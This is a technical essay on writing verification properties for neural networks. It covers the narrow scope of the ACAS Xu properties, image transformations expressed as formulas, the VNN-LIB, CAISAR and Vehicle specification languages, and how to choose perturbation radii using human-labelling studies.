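The formulas cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3, with the intruder straight ahead and approaching, has this precondition:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

The two aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, no turn of three degrees per second will keep them apart. The property is a reasonable check that the network has not learned something absurd, but a proof of it doesn't protect anybody. The condition on ψ is also lopsided. Headings run from −π to π, and both ends mean "exactly opposite", but an intruder 2 degrees off head-on meets the condition on only one side.

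The formula for property 6 restricts ψ to an interval 0.005 radians wide, less than a thousandth of all possible headings, although its description sounds broader: the network should advise no turn when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Six of the ten properties apply to only one of the 45 networks. The computation required may partly explain these narrow scopes, as property 7 covers every direction, heading and speed in the operating range and the verifier did not finish checking it.

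A larger omission is that each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision results from many. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Starting from near collisions, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, they worked backwards second by second to see whether any ordinary starting position could lead there. To make this feasible, they analysed a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid, then replayed each dangerous encounter on the original networks.

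The search usually found a genuine near collision in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back. Random simulation finds such cases much less easily. About 17 of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in a near collision. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster, but they found another near collision in the original version at 964 feet per second.

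In one of these encounters, the advice jumped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. It suggests a semantic invariance property that the checklist could have supplied without any knowledge of aviation, which is that two descriptions of the same situation must receive the same advice.

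Other researchers added single-decision properties, and *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) extends the list to fifteen. One addition covers the same distant, slow intruder as properties 1 and 2 but requires "clear of conflict" to be the best option, which is closer to what a pilot would expect than a score below 1,500.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to derive candidates from the network itself. The method records which of the network's units are active for each of 384,221 example inputs and looks for patterns of activity that always occur with the same advice. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with a given pattern receives that advice. The researchers proved 3,600 such statements about one ACAS Xu network and turned them into ranges for the five inputs. In one of them, the network advises no turn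 when the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, within certain ranges of direction and speed. Domain experts confirmed that some of the results were valid and new to them.

Mined statements describe what a network does, including its mistakes. A verifier can prove that a network always gives bad advice in some region, so a mined statement becomes a requirement only when an expert on the task agrees with it. Still, the expert may find it easier to judge a concrete statement than to write one from scratch.

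### Why images are harder

The experts could judge these statements because someone who knows aircraft can picture an intruder 35,000 feet away and say whether a turn is necessary. The ACAS Xu engineers could also plot the advice as a coloured map seen from above, with one dot for each position of the intruder, and look for stray patches. They could look up the reference answer in the original table wherever they were unsure.

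Nobody could say whether a handwritten digit should count as a 7 whenever its 391st pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.6. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that mined statements about images may be hard to interpret, and instead highlights the pixels that matter for a prediction. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness property for one small image, which is a single line of mathematics, takes a couple of thousand lines in the standard file format for verification problems.

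People who specify image classifiers therefore describe the permitted pictures using a few meaningful quantities, such as the angle of a rotation or the density of fog. An expert can then discuss 5 degrees of rotation or 50 metres of visibility much as an aircraft engineer discusses feet and seconds. The expert still has to trust that the formula for fog produces pictures that look like fog.

### What official texts ask for

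Standards and laws mostly set out a process and leave the applicant to choose which properties to verify.

The most closely related standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, which gives a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps a team organise the proofs it attempts, but the team has to specify which input changes the network should tolerate. For a road-sign reader, those changes depend on the road and the car.

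EASA's guidance is more specific about the preparation. In the second issue of its Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants to identify the people who will use the system and their tasks, to document how the system will operate and under which conditions, and to break its functions down to the lowest level. Applicants should also record how they collected users' views and took account of them. These objectives closely match the first steps of the procedure above, though the applicant decides what goes into each document. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026.

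EASA is also turning such guidance into formal specifications. It drafted a first set, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 and the proposed third issue as its current texts.

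SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard for aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to a presentation on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard has to solve a traceability problem, because engineers can trace each piece of code in ordinary aircraft software to a requirement but cannot do this with a network's weights. The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it excludes functions whose failure would have the most severe consequences. Requirements come from the system level, and the draft ties safety to performance thresholds and accepted error rates, which the developer must justify for each product.

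The first SAE ballot received about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month.

Article 15 of the AI Act applies most widely and gives the least detail. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the measures against attack must cover, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not specify a transformation or a radius, or require a formal proof. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers have until then to decide what "appropriate" means for their system.

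### Signs of a poor list

No regulator supplies the list, so reviewers need other ways to judge it. A common weakness is that every property on it fits the available tool. Cordeiro and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the standard format could describe only one network at a time and needed special tooling to express properties that compare two arbitrary inputs. Monotonicity, semantic invariance, global robustness and some kinds of fairness all compare two inputs. A team that begins with the format may lose half of the checklist before anyone has asked whether the product needs those properties. It is better to write each property as a sentence first and mark any that can't be verified for now, so that testers know about them.

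A reviewer can also ask what would happen if a given property failed. For the sign reader, a failure under pixel changes of up to 0.1 might cause harm if an attacker could tamper with the signal between the camera and the network. In that case, the attacker belongs in the operational design domain. If nobody can describe such an attacker or any other harm, the property is probably on the list because researchers usually verify it.

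It also helps to know who contributed to the list. Verification specialists alone could have proved or refuted every ACAS Xu property, but they would have had no grounds for deciding that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. For a network that reads road signs, the relevant experts would include road engineers, camera makers and people who drive in the snow. They have probably not read the list if none of them has objected to anything on it.

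## Writing brightness, contrast, rotation and filters as formulas

A verifier cannot check the sentence "the network still recognises the stop sign when the picture is a little brighter" until someone replaces "brighter" with a function. The function g takes the original image c and one or more numbers p, the parameters, and returns a changed image. A range P for the parameters then fixes the perturbation set, and local robustness becomes:

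for every p in P: class(f(g(c, p))) = the correct class

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used this form in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* for an early catalogue of twelve transformations: four kinds of smoothing, contrast, brightness, occlusion, rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that the norm ball fits the form too. Every pixel then has its own parameter, so an MNIST digit has 784. The width of P is chosen separately.

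A network with four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the image has the values 0.6 (top left), 0.5 (top right), 0.4 (bottom left) and 0.25 (bottom right), and the network computes:

score = 3·(top left) − 3·(top right) + 2·(bottom left) − 2·(bottom right) − 0.4

A positive score means class A and anything else means class B. This image scores 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it belongs to class A. In effect, class A contains images whose left side is clearly brighter than their right side.

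### Brightness and contrast

The simplest formula for brightness has one parameter, b, and adds it to every pixel:

x′ = x + b

In the four-pixel network, adding b to every pixel changes the score by 3b − 3b + 2b − 2b = 0. The score stays at 0.2, so the network keeps its answer under any uniform change of brightness.

This result depends on letting pixels go below 0 or above 1, which an ordinary image file can't store. Image programs usually clip, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. With clipping, the top left pixel stops rising once b passes 0.4 while the other three continue, so the left side's lead shrinks until the score reaches zero at b = 0.467. In the other direction, the bottom right pixel reaches 0 at b = −0.25, and the score reaches zero at b = −0.35. Clipping therefore reduces the brightness changes the network tolerates from all values of b to those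 between −0.35 and 0.467.

A specification can also exclude every image that has a pixel outside the range. The sample robustness programs that Cordeiro and colleagues print for the specification languages CAISAR and Vehicle both do this. It is harmless in those programs because each pixel varies independently. With a uniform brightness shift, however, it can leave almost no images to check. If a digit has both pure black and pure white pixels, any shift pushes some pixel out of the range, so only the original image remains. A verifier would prove the property at once, but the proof would not cover any change in brightness.

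Contrast also has one parameter, a factor a that multiplies every pixel:

x′ = a·x

The weighted pixels of the example add up to 0.6 before the network subtracts 0.4, so multiplying every pixel by a gives a score of 0.6a − 0.4. This is positive only if a is above two thirds. Halving all the pixels gives −0.1 and changes the class. Clipping adds an upper limit, at a = 3.2. Photo editors often measure contrast from mid-grey instead, with x′ = 0.5 + a(x − 0.5), which makes light pixels lighter and dark ones darker when a is above 1. Compared with plain multiplication, this adds 0.5(1 − a) to every pixel, which makes no difference to the four-pixel network but could to another.

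Mohapatra and colleagues combine brightness and contrast in one formula with two parameters:

x′ = min(max((1 + ε₁)·x + ε₂, 0), 1)

Clipping z to the range 0 to 1 is the same as computing relu(z) − relu(z − 1), where relu is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks already contain relu, so the whole transformation can become an extra layer in front of the network. The enlarged network takes the two parameters as input instead of an image, and a verifier that only handles norm balls can check it using a ball around (0, 0).

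"Brightness" on a list of properties may refer to a slider in a photo app or to the light at dusk. Adding a constant to every pixel models the slider. When a lamp dims, every part of the scene sends proportionally less light to the camera, so multiplication is the better model, at least before the camera processes the picture. The four-pixel network passes the slider test at every setting but fails when the light drops below two thirds of its original level. For a road-sign camera facing a low sun, engineers may therefore want the multiplication formula, even though it is called "contrast".

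For colour images, there is also a choice between adding b to the red, green and blue values and converting each pixel to hue, saturation and lightness and changing only the lightness, as Mohapatra and colleagues do. A pure red pixel has the values (1, 0, 0). Adding 0.1 and clipping gives (1, 0.1, 0.1), while raising the lightness by 0.1 gives (1, 0.2, 0.2). Both are reasonable readings of "slightly brighter", but a proof for one does not automatically cover the other.

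### Rotation and other movements

Rotation moves pixels around instead of changing their values in place. If a program sent each pixel of the old image to its new position it would leave gaps, because the new positions rarely fall on the grid. Programs therefore work backwards, and calculate for each pixel of the new image which point of the old one ends up there. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, use this method at Airbus and the French Aerospace Lab, where they want to verify networks that find the runway during a landing. If x runs to the right and y runs downwards from the centre of the image, then after a clockwise rotation by θ the pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the point:

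x₀ = x cos θ + y sin θ
y₀ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

That point usually lies between four pixels of the old image. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them. Suppose the point is at column 3.3 and row 5.8. Column 3 gets a weight of 0.7 and column 4 a weight of 0.3, while rows 5 and 6 get 0.2 and 0.8. The pixel in column 3 and row 6 then contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the new value. If p(k, l) is the old pixel in column k and row l, and x₀ and y₀ are counted on the same grid, the formula is:

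new value = sum over all k and l of p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |x₀ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y₀ − l|)

Rotation has a single parameter, θ, but each pixel depends on it through sines, cosines and products. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes such properties as intrinsically much harder to verify than norm balls because of this dependence.

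A clockwise quarter turn needs no interpolation in the four-pixel image, because each pixel moves exactly into another's position. The new values are 0.4 (top left), 0.6 (top right), 0.25 (bottom left) and 0.5 (bottom right). The score is 1.2 − 1.8 + 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −1.5, so the class changes to B. The brighter left side is now the top, and the new right side is brighter than the new left.

For smaller angles the result depends on choices that the word "rotation" conceals. In the formula above, points beyond the edge of the picture contribute nothing to the sum, so the empty corners turn black. Mohapatra and colleagues extend the pixels at the border outwards instead, and weight the neighbours by their straight-line distance. Pei and colleagues don't average at all and round each position to the nearest pixel. Here is what three conventions do to the four-pixel example:

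| How the program fills in pixels | Clockwise angle at which class A is lost |
|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation, black beyond the edge | About 10.2 degrees |
| Bilinear interpolation, edge pixels repeated | About 12.3 degrees |
| Nearest pixel | 45 degrees |

The property "class A survives clockwise rotations of up to 11 degrees" is false in the first row and true in the other two. A four-pixel image exaggerates the effect because all its pixels are at the edge. The choice of convention should matter less for a large photograph with the object in the middle. A tilted camera would show new scenery in the corners, which none of the three conventions reproduces.

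Because of rounding, many slightly different angles produce exactly the same picture, so the perturbation set is finite and a program can run the network on every member. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues calculate that 95,496 angles are enough. If pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, brightness has 511 possible shifts and contrast has at most 65,536 distinct factors. Checking every case amounts to a proof, but only for pictures produced by this particular rounding, not for the smoother pictures produced by bilinear interpolation.

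Most of the remaining common transformations have short formulas:

| Transformation | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Take the value from (x − v₁, y − v₂) | 2 |
| Scaling | Take the value from (x/λ, y/λ) | 1 |
| Shear | Take the value from (x − m·y, y) | 1 |
| Reflection | Reverse x, y or both | 1, with three settings |
| Occlusion | Cover a square patch | 3 (position and size) |
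| Hue | Move every pixel the same distance round the colour wheel | 1 |
| Saturation | Add the same amount to every pixel's saturation, then clip | 1 |

Other researchers use the same names for different formulas. Pei and colleagues give scaling and shear two parameters each, one horizontal and one vertical, so their "scaling" includes stretching an image sideways. Mohapatra and colleagues shift images only by whole pixels, whereas Cohen and colleagues also allow fractions of a pixel. For occlusion, Pei and colleagues fix the size and content of the patch and vary only its position. A proof for a black patch does not cover the sticker in the road-sign example, because the attacker can choose any pattern.

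### Blur and photo filters

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a small grid K, the kernel:

x′(i, j) = sum over a and b of K(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

The simplest blur uses equal weights, so a kernel of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights of 1/9. Its only parameter is the kernel's size, which must be a whole number. Pei and colleagues use this blur and three related filters, which take the median, smallest or largest value in the square. An out-of-focus lens can blur by any amount, so a closer match is a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall off smoothly with distance. Its parameter is the width of the bell curve, which can vary continuously. Motion blur needs two parameters, the length and direction of the movement. Near the border, the kernel extends past the edge of the picture, so whoever writes the specification again has to choose the pixel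 values there.

Photo app filters are harder to specify because their makers rarely publish the formulas. Anyone who wants to state a property about such a filter has to write an approximation of the filter, which could be a chain of three steps.

The first step is a tone curve, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones while leaving black and white where they are. A simple one is u = x^γ, with one parameter. The second step mixes the colours with a matrix M of nine numbers:

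(R′, G′, B′) = M · (R, G, B)

A widely used matrix for making photographs look brownish and old computes the new red as 0.393R + 0.769G + 0.189B, with similar rows for green and blue. The third step, a vignette, darkens the corners by multiplying each pixel by 1 − k(r/r₁)², where r is the pixel's distance from the centre, r₁ is the corners' distance from the centre, and k sets the strength.

This chain has eleven parameters if all of them may vary. To describe one particular filter, the writer fixes them and adds a single parameter s for the slider that blends the filtered picture F(x) with the original:

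x′ = (1 − s)·x + s·F(x)

For a given photograph x, the filtered image F(x) is fixed, so the perturbation set is the line segment between x and F(x). A filter with a known range of strengths is therefore much simpler to specify than a rotation, even though F itself is complicated.

The result depends on the order of the steps and on when the program clips values. The red row of the matrix adds up to 1.351, so a white pixel gets a red value above 1. In a corner where the vignette multiplies by 0.6, that pixel's red value ends at 0.6 if the program clips before the vignette and at 0.81 if it clips afterwards. Albarghouthi's list of things a classifier should withstand includes "Instagram filters", but each filter needs its own formula, which may go out of date whenever the company adjusts the filter.

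### When the formula does not match the sentence

Albarghouthi's formula for brightness is really the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, in which the pixels move independently. A precondition that describes only brightness would be:

{ x = c + b, |b| ≤ 0.1 }

where b is one number added to all the pixels. The two sets differ enormously in size. With 256 grey levels, a change of at most 0.1 means moving up or down by at most 25 levels. Ignoring clipping, the brightness formula then allows 51 pictures. The l-infinity ball allows 51^784, a number with 1,339 digits.

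The difference determines the result for the four-pixel network. In a ball of radius r, the worst case lowers both left pixels by r and raises both right pixels by r. This lowers the score by 3r + 3r + 2r + 2r = 10r. The score starts at 0.2, so the network is safe only for radii below 0.02. At Albarghouthi's radius of 0.1, the image (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.35) scores −0.8. A brightness slider could make each of these pixel changes separately, but it can't darken the left pixels and brighten the right ones at the same time.

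The same network therefore tolerates every unclipped brightness shift and contrast changes only above a factor of two thirds, but it fails the l-infinity property at radius 0.1 and fails under a 90-degree rotation. Someone could call any one of these results a finding about the network's "robustness".

A proof for the ball also covers brightness changes, but it often fails because of other images in the ball that nobody was worried about. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this effect on several networks, including one that classifies German road signs. They first calculated how far the pixels could move under a given change of lightness and gave a verifier the resulting ball. On average, it could guarantee the network's answer only for lightness changes of up to 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving each pixel its own limit raised this to 0.005. Putting the lightness formula in front of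 the network as an extra layer raised it to 0.134, and dividing the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A search for counterexamples found failures at 0.365 on average, so there was little left to gain, and almost all of the apparent weakness had come from using the wrong formula.

Individual limits help so little because they don't connect the pixels to one another. The brightness formula requires all pixel values to rise together, and a list of separate ranges cannot express that requirement.

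For rotation, the more likely mistake is to rely on a norm ball that is too small, since turning a digit by a few degrees already moves the image far outside a ball of radius 0.1. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) makes the related point that norm-based sets do not capture the highly uneven regions that geometric changes produce.

A formula can also describe the right kind of transformation but allow larger changes than its author intended. Mohapatra and colleagues certified the same road-sign network against hue changes averaging 2.31 on a colour wheel of length 6, where a change of 2 turns red into green. I'm not sure a network that reads road signs should ignore a change that large, since colour is an important part of a sign's meaning.

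Many of these mismatches are much easier to see in pictures than in a formula. Someone can generate a few dozen images from the perturbation set, including some from the ends of the range, and show them to whoever wrote the requirement. A road engineer who asked for changes in brightness will notice if the stop signs are speckled instead.

### What the specification languages can express

The l-infinity ball is also popular partly because of the file format people use to give properties to verifiers. Version 1.0 of this format, VNN-LIB, numbers the network's inputs and outputs and lets the writer constrain them. *The CAISAR Platform* gives a formula for what the format can express, with lower and upper limits on each input, limits on each output, and comparisons between outputs. An l-infinity ball is exactly a lower and an upper limit on each pixel. Someone who writes "brightness", "contrast"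 and "sensor noise" as independent limits on each pixel ends up with three balls that differ only in their radii.

The writer also has to negate the property, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample and the verifier searches for an input that fits the description. To prove that an image stays in class A, the writer describes an input in the ball whose score is zero or less. The property is proved if the verifier shows that no such input exists.

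Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a successor with a formal grammar. For the four-pixel network, the l-infinity property of radius 0.1 looks like this (without the line that states the version):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [4])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.50) (<= X[0] 0.70)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.40) (<= X[1] 0.60)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.30) (<= X[2] 0.50)))
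(assert (and (>= X[3] 0.15) (<= X[3] 0.35)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

A counterexample exists, so the property is false. Three more lines keep the differences between neighbouring pixels as they were in the original image:

```
(assert (== (- X[0] X[1]) 0.10))
(assert (== (- X[1] X[2]) 0.10))
(assert (== (- X[2] X[3]) 0.15))
```

Now only uniform brightness shifts remain, and each scores 0.2, so the property is true. An MNIST digit would need 783 such lines. They would also fail for any shift that clips a pixel, because clipping changes the differences between pixels.

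Ladner and colleagues, who run the annual verification competition, write that version 1.0 could not express arithmetic constraints of this kind, but *The CAISAR Platform* says the format did accept linear constraints. Such disagreements are hard to settle because, as Roy and colleagues report, version 1.0 had no formal grammar and verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it.

Version 2.0 can also describe several networks at once, or two copies of the same one, so it can express monotonicity and global robustness directly. It can refer to values inside a network. The word "real" in the example explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as exact arithmetic, so the result may not hold for the rounded numbers in a computer. All the benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition were also available in the new format, and the organisers aim to move to it fully next year.

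Rotation still doesn't fit easily. The assertions offer addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, but no sine or cosine, and every variable has to belong to a network, so an angle can't be declared on its own. The grammar does allow the rotation to be declared as a second network whose only input is θ and whose output is required to equal the classifier's input. Cohen and colleagues do something similar outside the format by attaching the rotation to the classifier as its first layer. Either way, part of the specification is in the networks being verified, so a reviewer who reads only the property file won't see it.

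CAISAR automates this step. The user writes the property in a higher-level language, and the platform finds calculations that VNN-LIB cannot express, such as adding a number to an input before the network receives it. It moves these calculations into a new network file, leaving simple limits in the property. The developers restrict this to simple linear arithmetic because verifiers rarely support more. Brightness, contrast and the strength of a fixed filter qualify when the starting photograph is fixed, since each pixel is then a constant plus a multiple of the parameter. Rotation does not qualify because it uses the sine and cosine of the angle, which are not linear.

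Vehicle is a language with "for all" and "if" built in. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) explains that a specification can transform the user's variables before passing them to the network, so they need not be the network's inputs. A brightness property can therefore begin with "for all b", where b is a single number, and calculate the picture from b. The same feature lets people write limits in metres or radians and include the conversion to the network's units. The tool paper *Vehicle* (2024) presents this as a way to keep specifications meaningful to their readers.

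Units cause trouble with images too. Training programs commonly subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a constant before the network receives it. If the constant is 0.3 and somebody writes a radius of 0.1 for the rescaled values, the property covers changes of only 0.03 in the original image, and the mistake isn't visible in the file.

Richer properties become possible as well. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Vehicle for a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, x₀ and x₁, and the property is:

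|x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The postcondition depends on the inputs as well as the output, so separate limits on each could not express it. A proof about the whole car also requires this property. The car never leaves the road if the network satisfies the property, the wind never changes by more than 1 per time step, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

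A better specification language does not make the verifiers any stronger. Daggitt and colleagues note that most verifiers accept only ranges or linear constraints, although some recent ones handle polynomials. *The CAISAR Platform* shows that problems can also arise between the language and the verifier. Its developers rewrote the ten aircraft properties in feet and radians and let the platform add the conversion to the network. The verifier PyRAT had proved six of the ten in the network's own units, but it proved only two of the rewritten ones and ran out of time on the other eight. The Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that the ordinary version had proved in the original units. The developers traced part of the problem to differences between the two versions of Marabou and reported it. A team that wants readable properties may therefore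 have to keep two copies, one in physical units and one in the network's units, and check by hand that they agree.

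## Deciding how large a change the answer must survive

A formula for brightness or rotation describes a kind of change, and the range of its parameter sets how much of that change the network must tolerate. A range can be too narrow to matter. With 256 levels per pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A proof for an l-infinity ball of radius 0.003 around a stored photograph therefore covers no other photograph that could be stored in that format.

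A range can also be so wide that the property requires a wrong answer. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, and a photograph darkened to black shows nothing. The four-pixel network failed the l-infinity property of radius 0.1 because it put the image (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.35) in class B instead of A. But class A is for images with a brighter left side, and this one is brighter on the right in both rows, so B is the correct answer and the radius was too large.

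### Over-sensitivity and over-invariance

A classifier is *over-sensitive* where its answer changes but should stay the same, and *over-invariant* where its answer stays the same but should change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both errors by comparison with an oracle, in practice a person, who gives the right answer for any image. Local robustness rules out only over-sensitivity, so a network that answers "7" to every image is still locally robust around every image of a 7.

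To study over-invariance, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest when it picks a class. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was about as accurate as common designs, and a search-based version of the method produced similar failures in an ordinary network.

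In another experiment, researchers added one pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the digit's class. Two networks learned to classify the training digits without error. When the researchers left the extra pixel out of the test digits, the networks got 73.8% and 57.1% of them wrong, because they had learned to classify without using much of the digit's shape. A training method that discourages the network from leaving useful information in outputs not used for classification cut the second network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%.

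These altered images could lie at any distance from the originals, so the experiments don't reveal whether a particular radius is too large.

### The trade-off

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, connect the two errors to the radius. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the distance to the nearest image that belongs to another class.
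2. Distances between pixels do not match what people see. For many images x, some image x₁ therefore lies further away than ε*(x) and still shows the same thing as x.
3. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the ball leaves out x₁. The network may misclassify x₁ despite the proof, which is over-sensitivity.
4. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image x₂ of another class. A proof then guarantees that the network gives x₂ the wrong label, which is over-invariance.

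In one example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that a viewer would hardly notice. Any l2 ball around the original photograph that contains the noisy image also contains the pineapple image.

A distance measure that always agreed with the oracle would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image by finding the closest labelled example. Setting a radius is therefore difficult because we have no definition of a cat.

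The argument against large balls is stronger than the argument against small ones. If a ball is too large, proving the network robust over it guarantees that the network makes an error somewhere inside. A ball that is too small only leaves x₁ unchecked, and another property, such as one about rotation, might cover x₁. This is a good reason to choose a small ball and add a few semantic transformations, even though most new photographs will lie outside every verified ball.

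### People's labels inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a training digit of another class that looked similar after small shifts and rotations, then altered the test digit to resemble it as closely as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

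| l-infinity radius | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 on the digits altered within that radius. On the digits altered by the program, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was mathematically correct and the network kept its answer as certified, but that answer was wrong for most of the hand-edited digits.

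Radius 0.3 is a common choice for MNIST, and Melis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 93.98% at that radius. If about a quarter of digits have a neighbour within 0.3 that most people read as a different digit, then the proofs for roughly a fifth of all test digits must guarantee a wrong answer somewhere within that distance. The estimate is rough because it relies on few hand-edited digits, but it suggests that higher certified accuracy at this radius is not always an improvement.

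*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off and a way to reduce it. Training an MNIST network against attacks of up to 0.3 raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, but its agreement with people on the earlier study's hand-made digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Adding 500 altered digits, labeled by people, to the same training run gave 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement with people. This network still scored lower on each measure than the best network for that measure.

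Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a similar problem in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked an unusually robust network, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range, and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. By their labels, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

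The panel was small, with only three colleagues, and some of the photographs were hard to recognise even before the attack. But the panel's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out altered images that people would relabel but the network would not. If the panel's labels are right, a network with 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 would have to give answers that people reject for at least 7% of the test images.

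### Measuring the conditions of use

For a real product, the most direct way to set a range is to measure how much the conditions vary. Suppose the makers of a road-sign reader find that the camera can sit up to 1 degree crooked in its mount and that the car leans by up to 4 degrees in bends. The property should then cover rotations of 5 degrees either way. If they also find that on the darkest drives in the operational design domain, the camera receives half as much light from signs as in the reference photographs, the property must also cover multiplying every pixel by a factor as low as 0.5.

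The four-pixel network would fail that requirement, because it stops predicting class A when brightness falls below two thirds of the original. Its makers could retrain it, fit brighter headlights or exclude dusk from the domain. They could also get a proof by raising the limit to two thirds, but it would not cover the darker images the car would still encounter at dusk.

Measurements apply only to the place and equipment they come from. Hu and colleagues remark that heavy snow may matter less to cars in the tropics. A year of driving may also not include the worst conditions the car will encounter, so someone has to decide how far the specified range should extend beyond the recorded extremes.

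Some conditions can also leave too little information in the image to recognise a sign. On an unlit road, for example, a sign may come out black, and no network can read it. The specification should require recognition only while the sign is legible, and should otherwise require a different response, such as slowing down.

### Asking people what they can still recognise

Researchers can test how much an image can change before people misread it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early attempt, in which 349 people classified altered MNIST digits. When the alteration affected less than 14.29% of the pixels, they classified about 90% of the digits correctly, slightly fewer than when the digits were unaltered.

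Hu and colleagues worked with photographs and more kinds of change. They measured each change by the visual information it removes, because the same brightness setting can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. Their measure, Δv, is based on an established image-quality formula and runs from 0, for a change that is invisible or improves the picture, to 1, when nothing of the original remains.

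Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and decided whether it had shown a car. For each of the eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures. The team collected these 40,000 judgments and another 40,000 for the originals. They sorted the pictures by Δv and looked for the value at which people's accuracy first fell significantly below that for the originals. They also found a threshold for consistency, where people stop giving the same answer as for the original, whether or not that answer was right.

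| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to Δv | Consistency holds up to Δv |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
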